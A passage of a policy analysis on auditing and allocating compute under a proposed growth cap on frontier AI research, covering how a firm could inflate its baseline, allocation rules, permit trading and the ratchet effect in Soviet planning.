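A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and many AI chips can do about twice as many operations a second in the 8-bit format. If the baseline counts raw FLOP, Leader could almost double its figure by moving jobs to the 8-bit format, with the same chips running for the same hours. Counting chip-hours avoids this, but then auditors have to know which chips were used, because Nvidia's H100 does about three times as many 16-bit operations a second as its predecessor, the A100.

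Ordinary job records may not show which model of chip a job used. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a web page about one of its computing clusters, reports 810,100 hours of use in the year to date on GPUs, the type of chip most common in AI. It notes that the accounting software records that a job used a GPU, but not which model. If a firm kept its logs this way, auditors could confirm the number of hours and still misjudge the amount of computing by a factor of three.

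Outsiders can check only a firm's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates, first released in September 2026, of the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use or rent, each with a 90% range. With these estimates, outsiders could probably spot a firm that claimed three times its real total, but they would not spot one that relabelled a fifth of its chips, because relabelling doesn't change the total.

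Developers publish little that would help check their starting figures. OpenAI never disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, so the published figures for it are outside estimates. Anthropic's stock-market filing covers spending, but spending is a poor guide to FLOP because short-term rental costs much more than a long-term contract. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute for regulators, but not to publish it. This requirement covers individual models rather than all of a firm's research.

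### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

Larsen and Dean's proposal of November 2026 would create many of the missing records. They call it Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, and it has three steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips in one database, with the number of GPU-hours. Depending on the type of job, the entry also lists details such as the user, the type of chip, the model, the data, and whether the output feeds into training.
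2. AI systems and human reviewers classify each job by whether it improves capabilities. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the share of compute that went to each use, and an independent auditor verifies it.

A log like this would let auditors run most of the checks in the table. Leader could leave a data centre out of the log, but purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use would help auditors check that it was complete. According to the United Nations, inspectors can verify the amount of compute and how it is allocated, either now or in the near future. The AI Futures Project would give auditors roughly the access of a privileged employee. It also suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough on their own if the penalties for lying were harsh.

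Larsen and Dean designed the disclosures for a limit on current research, not for reconstructing a past year. The baseline year in the US timetable ends in August 2026, before they published the proposal. Leader's records from that year may be incomplete, and it might routinely delete some of them before anyone asks for them. A past baseline year carries this risk, which the bill's sponsors could reduce by ordering firms to keep their job records, chip invoices and electricity bills from the day the bill is published, and by setting a low default figure for any period a firm can't document.

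### How the incentive reverses when the cap starts

Leader gains by labeling customer service as research in the baseline year and research as customer service once the cap starts, and the two gains add up. Suppose Leader uses 100 units for research and 30 for customer service in the baseline year but labels 20 of the customer service units as research. It reports 120 units of research and gets a year 1 allowance of 180. If it then labels 20 units of research as customer service in year 1, it can use 200 units for research, a third more than the 150 that accurate reports would have allowed.

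Auditors could catch this by comparing the compute that Leader says it used for customers with the number of requests it answered. Leader reported 10 units for customers in the baseline year instead of 30. If traffic doubles in year 1 and each request takes as much compute as before, Leader needs 60 units but reports 80. The reported compute per request has quadrupled, although the true figure hasn't changed. In practice, changes in models and chips also affect compute per request, so a 20% rise would prove little, but Leader would have to explain a quadrupling.

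The definition of research creates a similar problem. Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities compute includes safety work that also makes models better. This breadth suits a cap because it leaves fewer places to hide research, but in the baseline year it gives Leader a reason to claim that its safety tests were improving its models. If those tests took 10 units, including them would raise the year 1 allowance by 15. Leader gains nothing if the tests also count in year 1 and have grown by 50%, but it gains the full 15 if it can by then relabel them as work that doesn't improve its models.

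The same auditors should therefore classify both years under the same rules. If the definition changes later, they should apply the new one to the baseline year as well. They should also investigate any type of job whose label changes around the start date.

### An audit of Leader's claim of 130 units

Suppose Leader's ordinary research took 100 units in the baseline year, but it reports 130. The extra 30 consist of:

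- 5 units from counting low-precision operations at full value;
- 4 units on chips that an affiliate rented, used and reported itself;
- 6 units of idle capacity;
- 10 units of customer service;
- 5 units of pointless experiments that really ran.

If the claim succeeds, Leader's year 1 allowance is 195 instead of 150, a head start of nearly eight months under a 50% cap.

The auditors first check the total. Leader's report lists 130 units for research, 20 for customers, 12 for misuse filters and safety research, and 5 idle, which makes 167, but its chip invoices and cloud bills account for only 158. The auditors convert everything to hours on a standard chip and compare Leader's report with the affiliate's. This reveals the 5 units of low-precision operations and the affiliate's 4 units, and removing them lowers the research claim to 121. Checking the total can't reveal the other false units,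 because they come from chips that Leader really had.

Next the auditors look for idle chips, which use much less power than busy ones. They need power readings for individual racks, because the normal variation in a whole data centre's electricity bill could hide a difference of 6 units out of 158. The readings show that 11 units of capacity sat idle instead of the 5 that Leader reported, so the claim falls to 115.

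To find the customer service, the auditors examine a random sample of the remaining research jobs. They draw the sample by chip-hour, so that a job using a thousand chips is a thousand times as likely to come up as a job of the same length on one chip. The true share of customer service is 10/115, or 8.7%. With a sample of n chip-hours, the 95% margin of error on a share s is about

2 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

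For a sample of 400 chip-hours, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, or about 3 units. A sample of 1,600 would halve it. With the smaller sample, the auditors would typically estimate that between 7 and 13 of the units are customer service. If they remove their central estimate of 10, the claim falls from 115 to 105.

| Step | Units removed | Claim afterwards | Year 1 allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
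| Leader's report | None | 130 | 195 |
| Check the total against bills and the affiliate's report | 9 | 121 | 181.5 |
| Read the power use of each rack | 6 | 115 | 172.5 |
| Sample the job records | 10 | 105 | 157.5 |
| Honest figure for ordinary research | – | 100 | 150 |

Records alone would not expose the pointless experiments, because the chips did run, the bills are genuine and the jobs are logged as research. Auditors could ask who read the results, but researchers also ignore the results of many honest experiments. Testimony from an employee who was told to keep the chips busy would be better evidence, which is a good reason to protect and reward whistleblowers. If nobody comes forward, Leader keeps a head start of about six weeks.

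The regulator also has to decide how to handle the margin of error. It could subtract the upper estimate of 13 units instead of 10, which would give Leader a baseline of 102. This would encourage Leader to keep clear records and pay for a larger sample. But an honest firm with poor records would also lose a few units, so the regulator should publish the rule well before firms submit their figures.

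Correcting the figure is not enough to deter a false claim, because Leader would lose nothing by trying. The 30 units are worth about $7.1 billion to it at the lower value of permission. If the chance of detection is q, and detection removes every false unit, the fine has to exceed

gain × (1 − q) / q

The fine would have to be at least $1.8 billion if the chance of detection were 80%, and as large as the gain if it were 50%.

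The regulator could avoid putting a price on compute by deducting the penalty from the firm's baseline. At a 50% chance of detection, it would deduct two units for each false unit found. If auditors found 25 false units, they would cut Leader's claim from 130 to 80, leaving it with a year 1 allowance of 120, which is 30 less than if it had told the truth. Firms will make some honest mistakes, especially over number formats and rented chips, so the regulator should correct errors below a set margin without a penalty. Leader would then probably exaggerate up to that margin, but with a margin of 3% it would gain a head start of less than a month.

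## Choosing between a baseline for each firm and one for the industry

A firm gains from a false report because regulators base its allowance on its own record. They could weaken that link by setting one limit for every firm or a total for the whole industry, or remove it by ignoring past use. These choices also determine how much research each firm may do, so firms would argue over them even if nobody cheated.

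### First-year allowances on five bases

In the baseline year Leader used 100 units, Second 60 and Entrant 10, which makes 170. Growth of 50% takes the industry to 255. Regulators could set the allowances in five ways:

- **Own history.** Each firm may use 150% of its own baseline.
- **One limit from the frontier.** Regulators take the largest firm's figure, add 50% and apply the result to everyone.
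- **Fixed total, divided by history.** The law sets the industry's total at 255, and each firm gets the same share of it as it had of past use.
- **Fixed total, divided another way.** Regulators auction the 255 units or split them equally.
- **Share of current compute.** Each firm may use 15% of whatever compute it has this year for research, as Larsen and Dean propose.

The last three columns of the table show how much extra first-year allowance a firm earns by using one more unit in the baseline year.

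| Basis | Leader | Second | Entrant | Leader's reward | Second's reward | Entrant's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 150 | 90 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One limit from the frontier | 150 | 150 | 150 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed total, by history | 150 | 90 | 15 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| Fixed total, auctioned | 150 | 90 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed total, equal split | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
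| 15% of current compute | 74 | 44 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auction row depends on how the firms bid. On Nardo's trend they would want about 316, 190 and 32 units. If they all cut back by the same percentage as the price rises, each gets 47% of what it wanted, which happens to match the division by history. The last row assumes that every firm splits its compute as in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure and that its total compute follows the same trend.

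The total in the third row has to be a fixed number written into the law. If regulators instead set it at 150% of everyone's recorded use, an extra unit from Leader raises the total to 256.5 and Leader's part of it to 151.5. Leader gains as much from that unit as it would under a baseline for each firm, so a rule can use an "industry total" and still do nothing about rushing.

### One limit for every firm

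Under a common limit taken from the largest firm, Second and Entrant gain nothing by inflating their records. Leader gains as much as it would with a separate baseline for each firm, because its figure is the common baseline. But Second's limit rises by the same amount, so rushing gives Leader no advantage over Second. If Leader cares more about staying ahead than about how much research it does, it may not rush.

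A common limit also gives the firms a reason to cooperate. Suppose Second rents 30 units of its compute to Leader for the baseline year. Leader reports 130 units, and both firms get a limit of 195 instead of 150. Second loses half a year's research but can then use all 190 units it wants. An auditor would find that the rented chips ran real experiments under an ordinary rental contract.

Regulators could use the average of all firms instead of the largest. The average here is 56.7, so a 50% increase gives a limit of 85, and Leader would have to cut its research by 15%. To keep the limit at 150, regulators would have to multiply the average by about 2.65. One more unit from any firm would then raise everybody's limit by 0.88. Leader gains less from each unit it adds, but Second and Entrant can now raise the limit too. Writing the starting number into the law, or taking it from a past year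 as Nardo did, avoids the problem for either version.

The larger objection to a common limit is that it allows much more research, because followers can catch up while it binds only the leaders. felipecalerof notes that this is worse for some types of risk. In the example, if Second and Entrant grow on trend, they reach the limit in years 1 and 4. By then each of the three firms is allowed to use 506 units, 1,519 in all, compared with a total of 861 under a baseline for each firm. The difference should concern someone worried about three companies racing each other, but it might not concern someone worried only about the most capable model, since Leader's own limit is 506 either way.

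Followers may find it harder to catch up than this arithmetic suggests, because they learn from the leaders, and a limit that slows Leader also leaves them less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely.

Under any company-level rule, published research and ideas that leak between firms could keep the field advancing even if every firm obeys its own limit. felipecalerof suggests that this might call for field-level caps as well, which would mean a fixed total for the whole field.

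### A contest for shares of a fixed total

With a fixed total, a rush can't loosen the limit on the industry, but it can still move allowance from one firm to another, as it did in the fisheries. The reward is greatest for the smallest firm. When Entrant adds a unit to its record, the gain comes almost entirely out of its rivals' shares. Leader already has most of the record, so each unit it adds partly dilutes its own earlier ones. Under its own baseline, Leader could expect to gain $48 million from one extra unit. On the same assumptions, a fixed total reduces the gain to about $20 million for Leader but only to $45 million for Entrant, if allowance is worth as much to Entrant.

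Entrant may not have the money or the chips to act on this. Suppose Leader rushes by 20% and the others don't. Leader's allowance rises to 161, Second's falls to 81 and Entrant's to 13. Second now has a good reason to rush too. If it also does so by 20%, Leader's allowance falls to 151, Second's rises to 91 and Entrant's falls to 12.6. The two large firms have used 32 extra units of compute to take 2.4 units of allowance from the smallest.

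A fixed total doesn't undo those 32 units of research, so it limits only the damage that a rush does after the cap starts.

### Selling the allowance

An auction gives firms no allowance for past use, so they have no reason to inflate it. It also lets a small firm grow. If Entrant had a promising idea and cut back only half as fast as the others when the price rose, it would get 23 units instead of 15, while Leader and Second would get 145 and 87. Allocating by past use would leave Entrant at 15 unless it bought more from someone.

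If allowance sells for $50 million a unit, the lower value used earlier, the first auction raises $12.75 billion. Leader pays $7.5 billion of that, on top of $15 billion for the computing. If regulators instead give out the same allowance for free based on each firm's history, Leader keeps the $7.5 billion, so it would lobby hard for that version.

A government might auction the allowance and return the money to firms to win over opponents. If it returned the money in proportion to past use, one more unit in the baseline year would earn Leader the price of 0.61 units in cash, which would restore the reward for rushing. To avoid this, the government would have to spend the money elsewhere, such as on safety research, or return it to firms by a rule that ignores their past use.

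felipecalerof raises a further difficulty while comparing taxes with caps. A price normally lets the most valuable activities continue, but this is no advantage if the firms willing to pay most are also the ones that bring the most risk. A firm close to automating its own research would probably bid very high. Regulators could limit any one firm to, say, 60% of the total, or admit only bidders with an approved safety case. With three bidders they would also have to watch for collusion, since the firms could agree to bid low and share the saving.

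An equal split avoids the bidding but doesn't match how much research each firm wants to do. Leader would have to cut its research from 100 units to 85, while Entrant would get 85 units and want only 32. The other 53 would go unused unless Entrant could sell them. Leaving units unused isn't obviously a flaw in a rule meant to slow research, but Leader would call the split arbitrary, with some justification.

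### A share of current compute

The 15% cap ignores past research, so Leader can't raise its allowance by relabelling last year's customer service as research or running junk experiments. It would still have a strong reason to rush, because its research would fall from 64% of its compute to 15% on the day the cap started, and finishing a model would be much easier before then.

The weakness is the growth rate. If Leader's total compute keeps growing at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so does 15% of it.

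| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% growth cap on Leader's own baseline | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| 15% of Leader's current compute | 74 | 234 | 741 |

The share cap is much stricter at first and looser from the second year. The AI Futures Project would prefer the reverse. It objects that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, and suggests adjusting the percentages as measured capabilities rise so that more of the slowdown comes late. Larsen and Dean think the year their cap might gain is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend that year setting up something more durable than the cap.

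Leader might well keep buying chips at that pace, even if it had to sell AI services below cost to be allowed more research. Under the cap, each extra unit of research requires 6.7 more units of compute, 5.7 of which have to do something else. If customers pay what those 5.7 units cost, the extra research costs Leader no more than it would without the cap. If they pay less, Leader bears the loss. When permission for a unit of research is worth $50 million, Leader can afford to lose about $9 million on each of the other units, or 9% of its cost. When permission is worth $200 million, Leader can afford to lose 35%. Selling below cost would benefit Leader's customers but hurt rivals that sell the same services.

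Firms with large customer businesses do best under this rule. A laboratory that only does research would have to find customers for 85% of its chips or leave them idle. Regulators should exclude idle chips from the total, because otherwise a firm could raise its research allowance by buying cheap old chips and never switching them on. Regulators would also have to decide whether a company that runs AI for its own search engine or advertising may count those chips. If it may, 15% of the total could cover all the research it wants to do.

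### The argument over grandfathering

History-based allowances favour whichever firm was largest, and the main argument for them is fairness to people who had already made plans. Leader built data centres, hired researchers and signed contracts when research was unlimited, and a sudden equal split would strand some of that investment. History-based allowances can also make a cap easier to pass. European carbon permits and American fishing quotas probably went free to past users because those users could have blocked the programmes.

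Leader's reliance argument supports less than Leader would probably claim. Leader's chips can still serve customers, so a limit on research doesn't make them worthless. A firm that expanded after it expected a cap also wasn't relying on the absence of one. The argument might justify counting Leader's research in 2025, but not a rush in 2027.

The objection to a baseline for each firm is that it rewards heavy past use, which is strange if the law exists because there was too much of it. The company that raced hardest gets the largest allowance, and the one that held back for safety gets less. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set out five tests for any intervention in AI research. Two are that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs, and should not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating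 power in a few companies. An allowance based purely on history fails the first of these two tests unless regulators give credit for pauses, and does badly on the second because Entrant can never grow faster than Leader.

Baselines for each firm also leave officials a lot to decide, such as which pauses to credit and which half-built data centres to count. The AI Futures Project argues that a compute-based slowdown applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. That argument holds for a common percentage but is weaker when each company negotiates its own starting figure.

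Philosophers have had much the same dispute about countries' carbon emissions. Most of them reject grandfathering, since having polluted a lot is a poor reason for being allowed to pollute more. A minority defend a moderate version, in which past emissions count for something, alongside other considerations, because people have come to depend on them and abrupt cuts do harm. The moderate view seems the more reasonable one for compute, and it is easy to put into a formula. Suppose regulators divide 80% of the 255 units by history and 20% equally:

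| Firm | All by history | 80% by history, 20% equally |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 150 | 137 |
| Second | 90 | 89 |
| Entrant | 15 | 29 |

Leader loses 9% of its allowance, and Entrant's nearly doubles, to almost what it would have wanted without a cap. Leader's reward for an extra unit in the baseline year falls from 0.61 to 0.49. If the law moved another 20% to the equal part each year, year 4 would be the last in which a firm's record affected its allowance. Leader would then have much less to gain from a high baseline, and it would have had four years to find other uses for its existing data centres.

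### Whether trading would undo a bad allocation

Economists who study pollution permits have a well-known argument that if firms can trade permits freely, the permits end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who received them first. The first allocation then determines who benefits financially, but not who pollutes or what the cuts cost.

Under the equal split, for example, each firm starts with 85 units. At a price of $50 million a unit, Leader wants 150, Second wants 90 and Entrant wants 15, so Entrant sells 65 units to Leader and 5 to Second for a total of $3.5 billion. All three then do exactly as much research as they would under the division by history.

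This reply takes the first allocation as given, so it doesn't cover the rush, when firms try to influence that allocation. If Leader and Second waste compute to enlarge their shares, they can't recover it by trading later. The reply also doesn't cover rules under which today's use changes tomorrow's allowance.

The textbook assumptions also don't hold well for a handful of AI developers. A firm in the textbook market is too small to affect the price and doesn't care who buys from it. But the United Nations notes that only a small number of companies have the computing power, and the AI Futures Project assumed three frontier companies in its risk calculation. In the example, Entrant is the only seller, and its customers are the two firms it hopes to overtake.

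Suppose instead that Leader holds a unit worth $50 million to it, and Second would pay $60 million. Ordinarily the two would trade. But if Leader expects to lose $15 million of business when Second uses the unit for research, it won't sell for less than $65 million, so it keeps the unit the regulators gave it. Leader might even buy allowance it has no use for, to keep it from Second.

AI rivals may be more willing to deal with each other than one might expect. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the companies of Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who are bitter rivals, have worked together to secure computing power. Start-ups have had a harder time. The hourly price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, and established suppliers now want multiyear contracts with larger down payments. One start-up, Arcee, lost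 a deal for both capital and computing capacity when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule. If allowance were as scarce as chips are now, Entrant might be able to buy it in principle but not in practice.

A market also needs a price that people can see. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, asked for comments on contracts tied to the cost of compute. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*, the regulator observed that firms mostly trade compute in private deals they don't report, and that compute may not yet be standardised, interchangeable or liquid enough. A market for allowances might still have too few buyers and sellers, even though the law can make every allowance identical.

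felipecalerof has a more basic doubt about copying carbon trading. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever someone emits it. A FLOP spent on frontier research is not interchangeable with one spent in a start-up, so a trade that moves allowance from Entrant to Leader may leave total compute unchanged and increase the danger. Efficient trading would be a mixed blessing if it worked.

### Splitting, merging and starting firms

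A common limit gives a company a reason to divide into two. felipecalerof notes that company-level caps encourage this, and that regulators would have to prevent it or count related entities together. The gain from dividing depends on how the cap is set. Under the common limit of 150, Leader could divide in half and use 300 units. Under the equal split, there would be four firms with 63.75 units each, so Leader's two halves would have 127.5 units between them instead of 85. With its own baseline, Leader would gain nothing, because two firms with baselines of 50 would get 75 units each, the same 150 in total.

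Leader could get around the 15% cap by spinning off its research. If its researchers moved to a new company that rented chips from Leader, Leader could book the work as serving an outside customer. The new company would then need its own limit, one that covers rented compute.

US export rules already target such arrangements. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more compute than roughly 760 H100s provide. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, the rule counts any firm whose ultimate parent is Chinese, as well as intermediaries that knowingly serve such firms. A data centre that won't answer questions about its customers counts as potentially in violation. A growth cap could include the same provisions. But Leader could still fund a formally independent laboratory and take its results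 in return, so regulators would also need to add together firms that share models or research, whoever owns them. ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the export rule, so the rule is not proof that the approach works.

A merger, by contrast, can raise the common limit. If Leader bought Second during the baseline year, the largest firm's record would rise from 100 to 160 and the common limit from 150 to 240, even though neither firm had added any chips. The merged firm would still be worse off, because the two firms could have used 150 each if they had stayed separate. A third firm that was already at the limit is therefore more likely to benefit. Regulators can avoid the increase by calculating the frontier figure as if the merger hadn't happened.

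The main trade-off between the baselines concerns new firms. If allowances are based on each firm's own history, new firms get none unless some are held in reserve. If every firm has the same limit, new firms can enter freely, but ten of them could add up to 1,500 units of research because the industry as a whole has no cap. If the industry's total is fixed, any allowance for a new firm has to come from another firm's. It doesn't seem possible to have open entry, a fixed limit on the industry and secure allowances for existing firms all at once.

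### National totals

A treaty would probably give each country a total and let its government divide it. If Leader and Second were American and Entrant were not, allowing each country 50% growth over its own past use would give the United States 240 units and Entrant's country 15. If the United States auctioned its units, Leader would no longer gain privately by rushing. But each extra unit used in the baseline year would still add 1.5 to the national total, so the government might encourage its firms to rush anyway.

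In January 2025 the United States announced a framework that capped the total processing power of the advanced chips that dozens of countries, including India, Israel and Poland, could import. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, compared it to wartime rationing. A company that earned a special certification could get more than six times the amount allowed for its whole country. The firm warned that companies without the certification were in a race with other importers for the available quota. The government said in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, so nobody learned how that race would have gone. The warning still shows how quickly advisers notice that a fixed national total with no rule for dividing it goes to whoever orders first.

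### Agreements between rivals

AI companies could agree among themselves, before any law is passed, to hold research to 255 units and divide it by past use. Economically, this would be the same as a cartel assigning production quotas to its members. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, could treat pacing as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, including the one for joint research, give only partial protection. Amodei also conceded in September that some forms of coordination that would matter for pacing are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

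Some bases for a cap would probably bring more legal trouble than others. A company that limits its own research to 15% of its compute and publishes the figure needs no agreement with anyone. Larsen and Dean hope that verified disclosures would let firms do this one at a time, in a "race to the top". An agreement to divide a fixed total would probably bring the most legal trouble, because each firm promises not to take a rival's share.

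Congress can remove the legal risk by imposing the cap itself or writing an exemption, but the economic resemblance would remain. If a statute freezes the firms' shares, Leader no longer has to worry about a better-run rival overtaking it in research. Some of the companies now asking for a limit would benefit greatly from one based on their own history.

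## The ratchet effect in Soviet planning and under a growth cap

A growth cap can keep distorting firms' behaviour after it starts if regulators base each year's allowance on what the firm used the year before. Soviet planners set factory targets similarly for decades, and managers produced less than they could to keep their targets low. AI firms would instead have an incentive to use more compute than they need, because that would raise their next allowance.

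### Why Soviet managers held back output

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target. A director whose factory fell one percentage point short of its monthly plan lost a bonus of 20 to 50% of basic salary, and sometimes far more. These figures come from Joseph Berliner's 1957 book on Soviet factories, which drew on interviews with émigrés, and are cited in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010). Beating the target brought a larger bonus, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, planners then based the next year's target on the higher output.

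Suppose a factory has a target of 100 units and could make 120. If the manager makes 120, planners may demand 115 next year, and one late delivery of steel could then cost the manager the bonus. If the manager stops production at 102, the manager earns the bonus this year and very probably next year too.

Workers in capitalist firms have done similar things. Laffont and Tirole (1988) mention garment workers at Levi's who hid stock to avoid looking too productive (*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*).

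Berliner's informants said that Soviet managers who were short of their target rarely invented figures but often "prolonged the day" by counting output from the start of the next month toward the current one. This helped a factory through a bad month but made the next month's target harder to meet.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews, and Harrison warns that Soviet émigrés were mostly low-level staff who often knew of events second hand. The theory is also less clear-cut than the conventional view that managers in this position would always produce below their potential, which Bain, Miller and colleagues dispute in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*. They consider a manager who gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. A manager who is about to lose the fixed bonus may well produce as much as possible,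 despite the effect on next year's target.

### What an extra unit earns

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, turned the manager's choice into a mathematical problem, weighing a reward now against harder targets later. A simple version needs three numbers:

- b is the bonus for each unit above the target;
- λ is the fraction of any excess that planners add to the next target;
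- r is the discount rate.

Suppose b is 10 roubles, λ is 0.3 and r is 0.1. The manager makes one extra unit this year, then returns to the usual output. The extra unit earns 10 roubles now and raises next year's target by 0.3 units, which costs the manager 3 roubles of bonus. Because output is lower relative to the new target, the target starts to drift back. Two years after the extra unit, the target is 0.21 units higher than it would otherwise have been, which costs 2.1 roubles, and after three years it is 0.147 units higher.

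These losses eventually add up to exactly 10 roubles. The manager pays back the whole bonus, and gains only because the money comes first and the losses come later. With discounting, the lasting reward is

b − b × [λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + …]

The series in the brackets adds up to λ/(r + λ), so the reward is

b × r/(r + λ)

With these numbers, the manager's net gain from each extra unit is 10 × 0.1/0.4, or 2.5 roubles. If the first unit above the target costs the manager half a rouble of effort, and each further unit costs half a rouble more than the last, the manager stops at 5 units above the target, compared with 20 without the ratchet.

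An impatient manager holds back less. If the manager has a 30% chance each year of moving to another job, and doesn't care what happens to the factory afterwards, the reward for an extra unit rises to about 6.6 roubles. Politics could make the present matter even more. In the late 1950s Aleksei Larionov, party secretary of Riazan province, promised huge increases in meat deliveries to help his career. Harrison reports that officials met the promises for a while by slaughtering breeding stock and counting some deliveries twice, which nobody mainly worried about next year's target would have done. The scheme collapsed in a national scandal, and Larionov shot himself.

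### Planners who can't promise to ignore what they learn

The formula assumes that planners announce λ and keep to it. But a planner who discovers that a factory can make 120 units may be tempted to demand all 120. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a planner who sets terms for one period, sees the result and then sets whatever terms look best for the next.

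In their model, a factory is either efficient or inefficient, and only its manager knows which. Suppose a bonus of 10 roubles a unit leads an efficient factory to make 100 units and an inefficient one to make 80. If costs rise with the square of output, the efficient manager gives up 20 roubles of profit by stopping at 80. The next year, a planner who knows the factory is efficient will take the whole surplus, but one who believes it is inefficient will offer easier terms. Those terms are worth 100 roubles to the efficient manager, or 90 after a 10% discount for the year's delay, so the manager gains 70 roubles overall by making the factory look inefficient.

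The planner could get the manager to be honest by raising the first year's bonus, because the manager would then lose more by holding back. In this example the bonus would have to exceed 21 roubles, more than twice what the planner would offer if it already knew which kind of factory it had. That may be too expensive, and Freixas and colleagues show that the planner sometimes does better to let both kinds of factory produce the same amount and learn nothing. The planner may even do better to set first-year terms that exclude the inefficient factory, though it would want both to operate if there were only one year.

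Laffont and Tirole allow for a continuous range of ability instead of two types, which makes the planner's problem worse. They prove that no first-period payment scheme can make every type of firm reveal itself. In the factory example, a manager who pretends to be 20% less productive loses 20 roubles now and gains 100 next year, while one who pretends to be 1% less productive loses 0.05 roubles and gains 5. Because a small lie costs almost nothing, some managers will always do better by lying.

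The remedy in both papers is commitment. If the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model could bind itself, it would ignore what it had learned and offer the same terms in both periods, and the ratchet effect would disappear. But they point out that the current administration can't bind future ones. Freixas and colleagues add that a planner may learn from other sources over time, and that a promise covering every possible discovery would be very hard to write. A US regulator would also struggle to commit, since a later Congress can change any schedule in the law.

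### Evidence from a laboratory and from company surveys

Experiments make it easier to tell strategic restraint from bad luck, because researchers can control what each participant knows. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) had participants act as firms and workers over several periods, with some information hidden from the firms. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

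A worker with other offers can leave an employer who raises the requirements, so the employer has less to gain from raising them. An AI developer can't choose another regulator without moving abroad, so the experiment without competition is the better guide to a growth cap. However, it was a laboratory game, and its participants did not run companies.

By contrast, *The Ratchet Effect*, an article in *Management Science*, rejects the ratchet effect based on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Companies did raise targets after good performance, but managers then found their targets easier to reach. These two findings are compatible. For example, if a manager expected to reach 100, reached 120 and then received a target of 110, the target went up but became less demanding.

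The decline in difficulty was larger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the theory. Soviet planners may have been worse at leaving managers some of the benefit of good performance. The survey evidence is a good reason not to assume that every rule based on past performance has a strong ratchet effect. It is less reassuring about a growth cap with a fixed formula, because nobody can choose to leave a firm some slack.

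### Leader's unused allowance

Suppose the law sets next year's limit at 1.5 times this year's use. Leader has an allowance of 100 units but has good uses for only 80. If it stops at 80, its next allowance is 120 instead of 150. Even if it uses every unit from then on, it gets 180 instead of 225 the year after. Its allowance stays 20% lower for as long as the cap lasts, which leaves Leader about six and a half months behind where it could have been.

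This is harsher than the Soviet example, where the effect of an extra unit on later targets faded by 30% a year because the manager went back to the usual output. Under the cap, the effect grows by 50% a year because a larger allowance lets Leader use more, which raises its next allowance further.

Leader can avoid the loss by using the other 20 units on something of little value. Let c be the cost of a unit of compute and w what the research is worth to Leader. A run with w below c would normally be a mistake. Under this rule it still pays if

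c − w < v × [(1 + g)/(1 + r) + (1 + g)²/(1 + r)² + …]

where g is the permitted growth rate, v is the yearly value of permission to use one more unit, and there is one term for each later year of the cap. The left side is what Leader loses on the run, and the right side is what it gains in later allowances.

The table uses the same values as before: $100 million for a unit, $50 million a year for permission and a 20% discount rate.

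| Later years in which the cap binds | Gain in later allowances from one unit | Least the unit's research must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $62.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 2 | $141 million | Nothing |
| 3 | $238 million | Nothing |

So Leader would run an experiment worth only $40 million if it expected the cap to bind for one more year, and a worthless one if it expected the cap to bind for two. Using up all 20 spare units costs $2 billion and preserves allowance worth about $4.8 billion over three years.

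The gain per unit is five times the $48 million that Leader could expect from a rush before the start, because the cap is now certain. But Leader has spare allowance this year, so it may doubt that it will need more later. If the cap binds in all of the next three years with probability q, and otherwise never binds, a worthless unit pays off only when q is above 42%. A higher discount rate also weakens the incentive, but may not remove it. At a rate of 50%, each later year adds $50 million, and a worthless unit still pays off after slightly more than two years.

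The $100 million also overstates the cost if the chips would otherwise sit idle. On Epoch AI's figures for a large data centre, running costs are about a tenth of the total if the firm spreads the up-front cost over five years. Leader could therefore run idle chips for roughly $11 million a unit, and would do so even if it thought it had only a 5% chance of needing the allowance.

The Soviet factory managers who held back output also hoarded labour, materials and equipment, because supplies were short and a factory that ran out could miss its target.

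### Hiding a low need for compute

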